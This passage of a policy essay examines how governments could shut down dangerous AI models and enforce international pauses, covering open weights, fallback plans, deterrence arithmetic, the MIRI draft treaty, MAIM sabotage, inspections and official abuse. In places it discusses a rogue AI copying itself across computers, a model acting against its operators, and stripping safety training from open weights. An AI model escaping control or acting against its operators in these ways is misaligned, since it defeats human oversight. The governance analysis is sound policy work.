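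The developer cannot repair these copies either. When Anthropic brought back Fable 5, it put a new filter between the model and its users. But someone who runs open weights can ignore an updated version, remove the filters and train the old version further to undo its safety training.

An overseer could still make a dangerous open-weight model much less useful. It could order popular websites to remove the files, forbid cloud companies to run the model, and fine businesses that use it. Most companies would obey. It could also find and close any data centre large enough to run thousands of copies. These measures would not stop a small criminal group from running the model on one server. If one server is enough to do the harm, a shutdown order would be effective only if it came before the developer published the weights.

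The same problem arises if an AI system copies itself to many computers around the world. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) considers three extreme responses that a single government could, in principle, carry out quickly: a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, a global internet shutdown, and specialised AI tools built to fight the rogue system. The pulse, which usually comes from a nuclear explosion, can damage electronics over a huge area and could destroy the power grids and equipment that keep hospitals running. An internet shutdown would leave every local copy intact. Nobody would consider such measures unless the alternative were worse, so studying them reveals little about how an overseer could deal with an ordinary dangerous model.

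### When hospitals depend on the model

A shutdown can injure people even if ordering it was the right decision. Suppose a hospital receives 200 scans a day, and its radiologists can read 220 a day with an AI model's help but only 120 without it. After a three-day shutdown, 240 scans are waiting. Once the model returns, the radiologists can read only 20 more scans a day than the hospital receives, so they need 12 days to catch up. If an older model lets them read 180 a day during the shutdown, the backlog is only 60 scans, which they can clear within three days after the newer one returns.

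An alternative therefore needs to be ready before the order arrives. It could be an earlier version of the model, a competitor's model or a manual procedure that the staff still practise. The hospital should also check what its software suppliers use, because two products from different companies may depend on the same model and stop together. It can test its plan by switching the model off for an hour on a quiet day. Agents that control equipment or move money need a safe way to stop partway through a task, because cutting one off abruptly could leave a machine running or a payment half finished.

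An outage at OpenAI shows how much can depend on such preparations. A power failure at a cloud company's data centre disrupted ChatGPT and other services. OpenAI had copies of its databases around the world, but it needed manual help from the cloud company to move a whole region's work elsewhere. Most services had recovered by 3:11 pm, but ChatGPT took until 6:20 pm. OpenAI then promised to make its systems withstand a long outage in any region.

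That improvement helps hospitals but makes closing a building less effective at stopping a model. If requests move automatically to another region, the model keeps running there, so the overseer has to make the developer stop it everywhere. The overseer could reduce the disruption by first blocking new customers and risky functions, then moving essential services to a fallback, and only then shutting the model down. There would be no time for these steps in an emergency that left only minutes to act.

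Good fallback plans also let the overseer justify a shutdown order on weaker evidence, because they reduce *C*, the loss from stopping a safe model. If hospitals and power companies have no alternative to a model, officials may hesitate to stop it even when the evidence is strong, and a developer whose model has become indispensable would be very hard to shut down.

Exempting hospitals from a shutdown order makes sense only for some dangers. In June 2026 the worry was misuse by hostile users, so the government could exempt organisations it trusted. If the model itself is acting against its operators, a hospital's connection gives it another way to do harm, so hospitals should be among the first to disconnect.

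## Making shutdown credible between countries

A government can close data centres on its own territory while a rival state keeps training AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a 2026 MIRI conference paper by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, estimates that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If China paused too but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, the next closest developer would probably catch up in a couple of years.

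If the leading AI project stops, a rival may take longer to catch up than the size of the lead suggests. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a follower that starts six months behind and gets 81% of its early progress from the leader's ideas. As the gap closes, there is less left to copy, so the follower takes 12 months to catch up. After that, the most advanced project is in a country where the first government has no authority. The first government can then stop it only by agreement or coercion, and both depend on the other state believing that cheating would fail or do it more harm than good.

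### The deterrence condition

Suppose a state has promised to stay below a training limit and is thinking of breaking it in secret. Let *G* be what it gains, compared with keeping the promise, if the project succeeds. Let *L* be what it loses if others stop and punish it, and *p* the chance that they stop it in time. Cheating doesn't pay when the expected loss, *p* × *L*, is larger than the expected gain, (1 − *p*) × *G*. Rearranged, the state is deterred when:

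*p* > *G* ÷ (*G* + *L*)

| Gain *G* | Loss *L* | *p* must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 33% |
| 10 | 5 | 67% |
| 10 | 1 | 91% |
| 100 | 5 | 95% |
| 1,000 | 5 | 99.5% |

The chance *p* covers all five steps from detection to execution. If each step works 90% of the time, *p* is 59%, which would not deter a state with *G* = 10 and *L* = 5. Each step would have to work about 92% of the time for *p* to reach 67%, and about 98% of the time for it to reach 91%. Raising *L* may be easier. With *p* at 59%, a loss of 7 would be enough to deter the same state.

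But *p* and *L* are the violator's own estimates. An intelligence agency with a secret way of finding hidden data centres may catch a violator, but the method will not deter one that does not know about it. Likewise, if *L* = 5 consists entirely of sanctions, and the violator believes there is only a one-in-five chance that other countries would impose them, the expected loss is 1 and the required *p* rises from 67% to 91%.

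A threat is most believable when carrying it out would benefit the state that makes it. In Gan's example, a country that catches its rival cheating restarts its own programme. Its payoff is 1.0 if it restarts and 0.6 if it waits, so the rival has good reason to expect a restart. Each country gets 2.5 if both keep the agreement, and a country that cheats successfully gets 3.2. In the terms used above, *G* is 0.7 and *L* is 1.5, so a 32% chance of detection in time is enough to deter cheating.

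That threshold is surprisingly low, but a state that cheated anyway would still succeed 68% of the time. And the response in this example is a renewed race, which would punish the cheating state but not shut anything down.

### When a state thinks the prize is decisive

Some leaders may come to believe that the first country with superintelligence would dominate all the others permanently. *G* would then be so large that only a *p* near certainty would deter them, as the bottom row of the table suggests. No inspection system described so far comes close to 99.5%.

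*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains why nuclear deterrence is a poor guide to AI races. A nuclear power that strikes first must expect retaliation, so the more destructive a war would be, the more it must stand to gain before a first strike is worthwhile. The winner of an AI race, however, might leave its rivals unable to retaliate. The danger of the technology doesn't restrain countries much either, because a country that holds back still suffers if its rival loses control of an AI system.

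A state might hold back if it doubted that it could control what it had built. Suppose success is worth 10 to the state, but there is a 40% chance that it loses control and ends up 10 worse off. The expected gain falls to 2 (0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10), and with *L* at 5 the required *p* falls to 29%. Scher and colleagues rely on this effect when they argue that leaders would find the political will for a halt if they understood the risks. The risk would not deter a leader who was confident that his own engineers could keep control.

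Fear of the other side also raises *G*, since a state that suspects its rival of cheating may see a secret project as self-defence. Inspections that find nothing therefore help lower *G*, provided both sides believe the results.

### Why an agreement gets harder to keep

Deterrence can weaken during a pause even if both sides comply. Gan assumes that the world's stock of chips keeps growing during the pause, so in the model a state that breaks out later has more compute and overtakes the frozen leader in less time. Overtaking the leader would take 12 months if the state broke out at the start of the pause, 8.6 months if it waited a year, and 5.7 months if it waited two. If inspectors took ten months to discover a violation, they would catch it in time if it began at the start of the pause, but not if it began a year later.

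When inspectors have less time to catch a cheat, they must work faster, which costs more. In the example, the two countries stop being willing to pay for enough monitoring after about 19 months. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement could last nearly 32 months, and if it cost twice as much, it could never start. If restarting took two months, the agreement would last only about 11 months. Combining the pause with safety research, with each side able to check the other's work, would make cooperation worth more and extend the agreement to over 25 months.

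Rivals of similar strength have even less time. If the follower had as much compute as the leader, it would catch up in 4.4 months, and no agreement would hold at the assumed cost of monitoring. Gan concedes that there is no evidence to guide the values the model assigns to survival and control, so the mechanism matters more than the number of months, which should not be read as a forecast. Plan A, a proposal from the AI Futures Project, would have the United States and China pause from 2035 to 2040, and Gan presents the clock as a test that any such plan has to pass. A pause that also limited the production of new chips would slow the clock, but it would greatly burden everyone who uses chips for something else.

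### A treaty with inspectors

The most detailed plan for an international halt is the draft treaty in the full 2025 version of *An International Agreement*. Its aim is to prevent superintelligence, which it defines as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. Its training limits are far below the usual regulatory threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP:

| Size of training run | Rule |
|---|---|
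| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Above 10²³ FLOP, if it further trains an existing model | Banned |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Needs approval and monitoring |
| Below 10²² FLOP | Free |

By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had used more than 10²⁴ FLOP. People could keep using these models but could not improve them much.

Before a run in the monitored range, the developer would have to hand over its code and data. An American and a Chinese inspector, both on site, would have to approve the run in writing, and either could refuse. If the model then showed worrying abilities or behaviour, the agreement's technical body could order a pause, in effect an international shutdown, until it considered the run safe. The United States and China, which would initially form the Executive Council, could each veto the order.

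Any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility open to inspection. Countries would have 120 days to find and register their clusters. The cap follows from the training limits. On optimistic assumptions about their speed, 16 H100s would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴, so a forbidden run on a cluster under the cap would be impractically slow.

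Better algorithms would undo this. If they cut the necessary compute by a factor of three each year, then after two years the same 16 chips could produce an equally capable model in under three months. The draft therefore also bans research that would make training much more efficient or help developers hide it. Inspectors would interview researchers and keep track of where they work. The commentary estimates that the top AI companies have around 5,000 researchers, few enough that monitoring them is conceivable. The research ban is still the hardest part to verify, because a small group with ordinary computers could work on a new approach unnoticed.

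A country could ask for a challenge inspection of a suspected site, and the host would then have 24 hours to let the inspectors in. Each country would have to accept up to 20 a year. But the Executive Council would have to approve every inspection by consensus, so China and the United States could each block inspections of their own sites. By contrast, the Chemical Weapons Convention, the model for this article, lets an inspection go ahead unless three-quarters of the members of its executive council vote to stop it.

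Getting both powers to sign probably requires the veto. Each would also run its own verification effort, using its intelligence agencies and everything the technical body learned. Using the veto would look suspicious, but suspicion may not be enough to justify the next step.

Except in emergencies, the response to a violation starts with measures such as sanctions, asset restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. If these fail, any member with credible evidence may take "protective actions", including cyber sabotage, chip seizures and military strikes on AI hardware. The attacker must explain publicly what it is targeting and when it will stop, and the other members promise not to retaliate. The council reviews the action only afterwards. Countries outside the agreement can be targeted on the same terms. A member that leaves must give 12 months' notice and surrender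 or disable its large clusters, and it can still be targeted.

### Objections to the draft

The obvious objection is that no great power would sign, and Scher and colleagues agree that in mid-2025 neither the United States nor China was worried enough to do so. They propose starting with transparency and confidence-building measures and adding the restrictions as governments become more concerned. Arms control has often developed this way, but usually over decades.

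The case against governments waiting for clearer evidence before pausing is that nobody can reliably predict when training will produce a dangerous ability, and that once a dangerous model exists, an overseer has to control inference as well as training. Scher and colleagues caution against relying on AI systems to solve the safety problems during a short pause, because early systems may be too weak for the job or too untrustworthy to be given it.

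Leaving the chips in place also makes cheating quick. A country that expelled the inspectors would have working data centres the next day, whereas a country without chips or chip factories might need a decade to build them. Scher and colleagues accept this risk to preserve the benefits of existing AI, and count on strong verification and the will to enforce the agreement. If a government's breakout took weeks, a series of penalties that began with visa bans would be far too slow.

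One of the draft's assumptions has also weakened. The commentary treated inference as the smaller problem because models in August 2025 did not seem able to speed up AI research substantially. In July 2026, more than a thousand employees of AI companies wrote in a public statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. If the companies are right, permitted models running on permitted chips could do the forbidden research. Inspectors would then have to check what the models were working on, which the draft's commentary describes as much harder than checking for training.

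### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose a form of deterrence that can begin without a treaty. They call it mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Under MAIM, any state that makes an aggressive bid for AI dominance should expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeds. The sabotage would start covertly and escalate, if necessary, to open cyberattacks and then to physical attacks on data centres.

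MAIM only partly resembles nuclear deterrence, because a state acts first to stop a project it finds threatening instead of threatening to retaliate after an attack. The main red line is an "intelligence recursion", in which many AI systems do AI research without people. In the deterrence condition, MAIM mostly raises *p*, while the draft treaty tries to raise both *p* and *L*.

Its critics doubt that *p* would be high enough. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) points out that Stuxnet, the cyberweapon that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. An AI developer whose training run is sabotaged can go back to its last saved copy. In the tabletop exercises the essay describes, the American and Chinese teams regularly slowed each other's projects through sabotage but never stopped them. A delay is a weak threat to a government that thinks world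 dominance is at stake, so the attacker would have to threaten something more valuable than the project, which brings the two countries closer to war.

Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND object that a state loses about as much by halting a project as by having it destroyed, since the project is gone in both cases. If that were exactly true, *L* would be zero, and a state would be deterred only if it were certain to fail. In practice, the violator also loses the money it has spent, and perhaps its data centres, so *L* is above zero but may be small.

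Detecting when a state crosses the red line is just as difficult. Automation of research increases by degrees, so a state can approach full automation without taking any single step that justifies an attack. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that observing a rival's progress reliably is harder than the plan assumes. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* considers this difficulty one of the most obvious differences from nuclear weapons. The original plan would use the threat of sabotage to make rivals accept inspections. MIRI calls this circular, because a state needs the inspections to know when to carry out the threat.

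Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that in most projections a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which leaves time to act. They also think that vague red lines can work. The United States has never specified how large a cyberattack would bring a nuclear response, and nobody has tested that threshold by taking down the power grid. Even a determined rival would have to spend heavily on protecting its data centres, which would slow it down and reveal its intentions.

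The power grid example is weaker than it looks because everyone would notice a national blackout, while a recursion could take place inside a building that looks like any other large data centre. Hendrycks and Khoja argue more convincingly that the danger of escalation comes from the race itself. States that fear a rival's superintelligence will consider sabotage whether or not anyone publishes a doctrine, and agreed steps with regular communication should be safer than improvisation.

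Barnett and Scher's *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) notes that the stability of this arrangement depends on each side remaining able to see and damage the other's projects. Developers have good reasons to improve their security, since criminals and spies also want their models. But *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, only the threat of missiles would be left. Hendrycks and Khoja accordingly advise against hardening projects in ways that rivals might see as a drastic escalation. A company that followed this advice would have to leave its most dangerous model somewhat exposed.

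Both plans end with the possible bombing of data centres. The draft's commentary cites as precedents Stuxnet, the American bombing of Iraq in 1998, and the Israeli and American airstrikes on Iran's nuclear facilities in June 2025. These offer limited support because neither Iraq nor Iran had nuclear weapons. China and the United States both do, so each government would doubt the other's willingness to bomb its data centres.

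MIRI proposes drawing red lines much earlier, at the making of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres, because outsiders can count chips but can't measure degrees of automation. States would then have to forgo useful AI well before it became dangerous. Hendrycks and Khoja expect sabotage to start a process that ends in verification and enforceable agreements, because states won't open their data centres without a strong reason. The two camps disagree mainly about what has to come first.

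### What arms inspectors have achieved

Rivals have accepted very intrusive inspections before. Under a 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory for thirteen years and watched every truck that left, while Soviet inspectors did the same in Utah. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, a 2026 proposal by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari from the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University, includes this case and draws on a database of 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties.

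Inspectors have been most successful at confirming what states declare. The IAEA carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 nuclear facilities. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has around 100 inspectors and has verified the destruction of most of the 97 production facilities its members declared.

Hidden programmes are harder to detect and stop. Before the 1991 Gulf War, the IAEA regularly inspected Iraq's declared sites but missed a secret weapons programme. It did better in North Korea, where it asked for a special inspection in 1993 after member states supplied intelligence about undeclared plutonium. North Korea refused, later left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and tested its first bomb in 2006.

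Detection alone achieves little, as the nuclear test ban shows. The 1996 treaty has never entered into force, so its organisation cannot send inspectors to a suspected test site, but its monitoring network, planned to have 337 facilities, detected all six North Korean tests between 2006 and 2017. North Korea knew that its tests would be noticed and that sanctions would follow, and went ahead because it valued the bomb more than avoiding them. The 1963 test ban left out underground tests because they were hard to tell from earthquakes. An AI agreement could likewise begin with only the training runs large enough for outsiders to detect. However, small runs are producing more capable models, so exempting them would become more dangerous over time in a way that exempting underground tests did not.

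Challenge inspections were supposed to deal with hidden sites. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention have been able to demand them since 1997, but none has. Andersson Sundén and colleagues explain that states don't request these inspections when a great power protects the suspect. Syria is the clearest case. It joined the convention in 2013, and OPCW investigators concluded that its air force used sarin in 2017, but Russia protected it and no member requested a challenge inspection. An accuser also risks exposing its intelligence sources, and looks foolish if the inspectors find nothing.

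Their remedy is to trigger inspections automatically, so that no state has to accuse another. A permanent network would monitor electricity use, chip exports, patterns of cloud use and data that companies volunteer, and an anomaly in computing activity would prompt an inspection. This would avoid the veto in MIRI's draft, but the trigger would need to have few false alarms, and a host country could still refuse to let inspectors in. States could also object to the threshold itself, which would shift the political dispute from individual cases to the drafting of the rule.

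The database offers some support for a new international inspectorate. Multilateral treaties use inspectors from an institution 47% of the time, compared with 5% for bilateral treaties. Institutional inspectors also make much more use of remote monitoring. But all ten clauses that forbid interference with satellites and other national technical means are in bilateral treaties. These figures describe the terms governments agreed to and don't measure how well those terms worked. MIRI's draft combines the two forms, with an international body for routine work and separate American and Chinese efforts to check on each other.

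AI would be harder to inspect than weapons in three respects. Sarin has no civilian use, but the same chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon, so inspectors have to judge what a model can do as well as find out what is there. The rules for chemical inspections have barely changed since 1997, while Andersson Sundén and colleagues expect AI capabilities to change every 6 to 24 months. International inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at frontier developers earn $500,000 to $3 million. The pay gap is the easiest of these problems to fix. Paying the 232 inspectors in Shavit's estimate $1 million each would cost $232 million a year, which is small compared with the cost of frontier AI, although a UN-style agency would struggle to defend such salaries.

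### What governments and developers have asked for

*Pacing the Frontier* asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". It argues that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. The statement lists 1,171 signatories, and Nolan (2026) reported more than 1,200 by 29 July. The signatories include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

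They signed as employees, so the statement does not commit their companies. It also does not mention verification or shutdown. Any tool that could slow all frontier AI development would need some form of both, but a signatory could support better tests or voluntary coordination while opposing an overseer with the power to close a data centre.

Governments have been no more specific. In November 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web reported that the signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. Later that month, according to Al Jazeera, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for AI risks within a year. On 30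 November, the British prime minister's office announced that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on keeping humans in control of AI.

| Initiative | Verification | Power to stop a project |
|---|---|---|
| *Pacing the Frontier* | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Paris Call | Outside testing "where appropriate" | None among its reported terms |
| UN call | "Independent oversight", with no method given | Not specified |
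| Manchester Compact (planned) | Independent checks | None among its announced topics |
| MIRI's draft treaty | Chip registers, resident inspectors, challenge inspections | Pause orders, then sanctions and force |

Neither the United States nor China signed the Paris Call. The two governments discuss AI, and Reuters reported that in talks in July, Chinese officials defended training models on the outputs of American ones. But the two governments' recent measures are meant to keep technology from each other. Since 19 November the United States has required licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, wherever those data centres are. In October China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies.

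Limits on China's access to chips both help and hurt the chances of an agreement. In Gan's model, a follower with less compute takes longer to catch up, so the limits would give the United States more time to respond to a violation. But they also push China to make its own chips, which an overseer that tracks chips through Western suppliers would never see.

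## Abuse of the power by governments and officials

Officials could use the inspectors, chip registers and legal orders meant for oversight to ruin a company, read its customers' messages or cripple a political opponent. Some critics think this danger is serious enough that governments should not build the system.

In *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics* (2023), a study for the free-market R Street Institute, Adam Thierer argues that worldwide surveillance of computing would not reliably prevent a catastrophe, because rogue states and groups would evade it, but would make repressive control of communication and movement much easier. He adds that officials could not watch only the bad research, because the same science underlies good and bad uses, so they would have to follow scientists in real time and judge everything they did. Thierer also doubts that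 governments would agree on who should run such a system. He quotes Tabarrok's *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* (2022), that global totalitarianism "is its own existential risk", a danger that Bostrom himself acknowledges. In a later post, Thierer accuses some policymakers of accepting this very real risk to avoid a hypothetical one.

Most of this argument concerns surveillance of all research, so it has less force against a national agency that watches a handful of developers. Two Princeton computer scientists, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, raise an objection that applies to such an agency too. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, they call an intervention extraordinary to the extent that it acts on anticipated harm, restricts people not directly responsible for the harm, and bypasses the normal process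 of government. An emergency order against a model that criminals might misuse meets all three criteria. An order against a model that has escaped its developer's control meets the first and perhaps the third, but not the second, because the developer is responsible for the model.

Kapoor and Narayanan expect such powers to grow. Rivals and open-weight models catch up with the frontier within months. A government that wanted to keep a dangerous AI capability rare would therefore soon have to restrict open weights, then online access to capable models, and perhaps the movement of researchers. They ask supporters of these powers to say in advance where they would stop.

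Supporters of a shutdown law can answer that the power already exists. In June 2026 the US government took two models offline using export controls, which Transformer called "the fastest and least answerable instrument it had". Rep. Ted Lieu wants the government to have "clear authority and process", according to *Reps. Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill*, his office's announcement of his AI Kill Switch Act. Without a law, officials could improvise again. This is a good reason to write rules, but a statute would also make shutdowns easier to order, so its value depends on the limits it contains.

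### Punishing a company for its politics or speech

An official with a grudge could use false alarms against a company without inventing a danger. In the earlier example of 1,000 training runs a year, an honestly conducted test wrongly flags about 20 safe ones. The official could pursue the alarm at a company that criticises the government and accept the explanation of a company that supports it, and each decision would look reasonable by itself.

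The AI Kill Switch Act leaves room for abuse. The Secretary of Homeland Security would redefine every year which companies the law covers, and the U.S. House of Representatives text allows that decision to rest partly on any factors "the Secretary determines relevant". CyberScoop's opinion article *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip’s mistakes* objects that the bill gives far too much discretion to the cybersecurity agency through which the Secretary would act. The Trump administration would decide when to use the switch, as Stan (2026) notes in *US bill would let DHS shut down 'rogue' AI models*, and later administrations would inherit that power.

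Regulators have used licences this way in other industries. R Street's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* cites threats by Brendan Carr, chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, to revoke broadcasters' licences over their coverage of the Iran war and late-night hosts' remarks about President Trump. Such a threat can change what a broadcaster says even if the regulator never revokes a licence.

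Courts offer some protection, but motive is hard to prove. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the NRA alleged that New York's financial regulator had offered to be lenient about an insurer's unrelated violations if the insurer stopped doing business with gun groups. The US Supreme Court ruled unanimously that this would violate the First Amendment if true. An appeals court later held that the regulator was immune from damages. In Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, two courts have so far disagreed about whether the government retaliated against the company's speech.

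A better safeguard could require the overseer, before issuing a lasting order, to run the same test on every model of similar ability and explain any difference in treatment. If five models fail and the overseer stops only one, a judge can see the unequal treatment without proof of the official's motive. These comparisons might take days, so in an emergency the overseer would have to make them after ordering a short pause.

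### Extracting concessions under threat of an order

A threat can be more useful to an official than an order, because it leaves less evidence. Suppose a company earns *R* a day from its model, would need *D* days to get a baseless order lifted, and could recover a share *c* of its losses from the government. If it believes the threat, it should be willing to give up anything worth less than:

*R* × *D* × (1 − *c*)

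If a shutdown order lasted 60 days, a company earning $68 million a day would lose about $4.1 billion without compensation. If an independent body could lift the order in five days, the loss would be $340 million, or $68 million if the company were also compensated for 80% of it. These figures leave out customers who never come back, so the true losses would be higher. Quick review protects companies even if they never use it, because an official who can only threaten a smaller loss has less leverage in private negotiations.

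The US government has recently made several such bargains. In August 2025 Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay it 15% of their revenue from certain chip sales in China in return for export licences, even though the export control statute forbids fees for licence applications. The same year, after a national security review, the government approved Nippon Steel's purchase of U.S. Steel only in exchange for a "golden share", which gives it special rights over company decisions. R Street reports that the administration then used this share, obtained through a review meant to protect national security, to stop the company from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois.

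AI developers could face similar demands. The Cato Institute (2026) reports that the government has taken stakes in more than 20 companies since 2025. According to R Street, officials have held preliminary talks with developers including OpenAI and Anthropic about shares or profits. *AI Should Answer to Users, Not Washington* (Huddleston and DeHaven, 2026) warns that a government cannot regulate an industry neutrally if it owns part of it. If the government owned shares in one developer, closing a competitor's data centre would increase the value of those shares.

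Private settlements, like the one that ended the June dispute, make this kind of bargaining hard to detect. *How Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority* (Center for Data Innovation, 2026) warns that companies may disclose fewer weaknesses if disclosure leads to recalls. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) attributes the "closed-door pressure" to the lack of a trusted, standard process for evaluating models.

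To counter this abuse, the law could list what an overseer may ask for in exchange for lifting an order, such as a repaired safeguard or a new test. The list would exclude shares, political statements and promises to keep factories open. Any settlement would have to be public, and a court could cancel terms unrelated to the danger.

### Stealing secrets through inspections

An inspector could take valuable information without copying a model's weights. A list of training settings, or a look at how a developer arranges its data, could save a competitor months of experiments. Thierer warns that scientists may abandon useful work if they fear losing trade secrets to official monitors.

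The best-known precedent is UNSCOM, the special commission that the United Nations set up in 1991 to find and destroy Iraq's weapons of mass destruction. Governments lent it many of its inspectors. Iraq accused them of spying, and in early 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the inspections to plant equipment and eavesdrop on Iraqi military communications. According to one account, the commission did not know about this. UNSCOM had left Iraq in December 1998, just before American and British airstrikes, and never went back. Its successor employed inspectors directly instead of borrowing them from governments.

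The Iraqi government was also hiding weapons information, so its complaints about spying were partly an excuse. A state that wants to end AI inspections could use the same excuse, and one proven case of espionage would make it convincing. The inspecting side therefore has its own reason to prevent theft.

One remedy is for the overseer to employ inspectors directly. It could also bar them from working for a competitor for some years, though it would have to pay them enough to accept this. The Chemical Weapons Convention's "managed access" rules let a site cover sensitive equipment or limit where inspectors go, provided it makes every reasonable effort to show its compliance in some other way. Confidential verification methods would give inspectors even less to steal. Covering equipment, limiting access and using confidential methods all slow an investigation, by hours if the two sides have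 agreed on the procedure beforehand and possibly by weeks if they have to negotiate it when inspectors arrive.

### From watching projects to watching people

Governments tend to use monitoring powers beyond their original purpose when the law is loosely worded and the powers are used in secret. The US bulk collection of phone records is a clear modern example. Section 215 of the Patriot Act, passed after the attacks of 11 September 2001, let the FBI ask a secret court to order businesses to hand over records "relevant to" a terrorism investigation. From 2006, the court accepted that nearly all of a phone company's call records could be relevant, because some of them might turn out to be. Companies then sent the National Security Agency (NSA) daily records of which numbers had called which, when and for how long, but not what people said.

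As a safeguard, analysts could search the programme's database only with a number they reasonably suspected of links to terrorism. They could then follow its contacts through up to three steps, so if everyone in the chain had 100 different contacts, one suspicious number would lead to about a million others. In 2009 the government admitted to the court that the NSA had also been checking new records every day against an alert list of 17,835 numbers, of which only 1,935 had met that standard of suspicion.

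The public first learned of this in June 2013, when *The Guardian* published one of the court's orders, which the NSA contractor Edward Snowden had leaked. Three months earlier, the director of national intelligence, James Clapper, had told a Senate hearing that the NSA did not "wittingly" collect data on millions of Americans. In 2014 an official oversight board reported that it had found no case in which the programme made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation. In May 2015 an appeals court ruled that Section 215 had never authorised the programme.

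Congress ended the bulk collection a month later with the USA Freedom Act. Under the act, phone companies kept the records, the government had to request them with a specific search term, and the secret court could hear from outside advocates. In 2018 the NSA began deleting three years of records from this smaller programme because phone companies had sent it some that it had no right to receive, and it later shut the programme down. The act had come two years after the leak, but nine years after the first court order. A court, congressional committees and a rule about suspicion were in place throughout those nine years, but almost no one who could have objected in public knew about the bulk collection.

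A British law of 2000 allowed local councils and many other bodies to carry out covert surveillance to prevent or detect crime. In 2008 the council in Poole used it to follow a family for three weeks because officials suspected them of lying about their address to get a child into a popular school. The council later told the family, and a tribunal ruled the surveillance unlawful in 2010. Since 2012, councils have needed a magistrate's approval and, with a few exceptions, can use covert surveillance only for offences that carry at least six months in prison.

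The AI Kill Switch Act contains similarly broad wording. Companies would need to be able to suspend any account, user or pattern of use that the Secretary identified as risking a violation of the law or of the product's own terms of service, which often forbid far more than the law does. The Secretary could order a suspension only after a covered incident, but companies would have the ability at all times, and an official could ask them to use it voluntarily even without such an incident.

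### Whether watching data centres stays different from watching people

Supporters of compute monitoring reply that inspecting a few large data centres is nothing like listening to everyone's phone calls. This is largely true today for training runs, but a data centre that serves customers holds millions of people's conversations. The traffic recorder that Cankaya and colleagues propose would let the overseer demand some of the original data for checking, including what users had typed. Monitoring AI projects without monitoring their users therefore depends on keeping such checks inside a confidential facility, deleting the data afterwards, and forbidding the police and intelligence agencies to use it.

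Falling compute requirements are a bigger threat to the supporters' argument. The table shows how the compute needed to train a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would fall at the two rates discussed earlier, a tripling of efficiency every year and the slower 1.9-fold gain measured in small models. The figures in the last column are invented, on the assumption that ten organisations own at least 100,000 chips and that the number of owners rises tenfold with each tenfold drop in the number of chips.

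| Compute needed | Chips for a 29-day run | When, at 3× a year | When, at 1.9× a year | Owners to watch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 100,000 | Now | Now | 10 |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 1,000 | 4 years | 7 years | 1,000 |
| 10²² FLOP | 10 | 8 years | 14 years | 100,000 |

A thousand owners is a manageable number, comparable to an ordinary regulated industry. A hundred thousand would include university laboratories, small businesses and some individuals, so the overseer would be monitoring people. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues already comes close to that level, because it would require registration of any cluster larger than 16 H100s and interviews with researchers. The claim that compute monitoring leaves ordinary people alone therefore already does not hold for that proposal.

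The law could preserve the distinction by forbidding the overseer to monitor anyone with fewer than, say, 1,000 chips, and by letting only the legislature lower that number. This would also meet Kapoor and Narayanan's demand for a stopping point. But in four to seven years, dangerous work could require fewer chips than the threshold and so go unmonitored. Kapoor and Narayanan would prepare for that by strengthening society's defences, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA and helping hospitals and power companies repair their software. They warn that a single breakthrough in cheaper training could undo a system that relied on restriction alone.

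Supporters who believe that a small hidden project could kill everyone will reject such a floor, and their assumptions justify rejecting it. But they are then defending the surveillance of people, and should argue for it openly. For everyone else, the reply holds for several years, as long as the law contains a floor and governments use the time to build other defences.

### Disabling rivals' AI during a seizure of power

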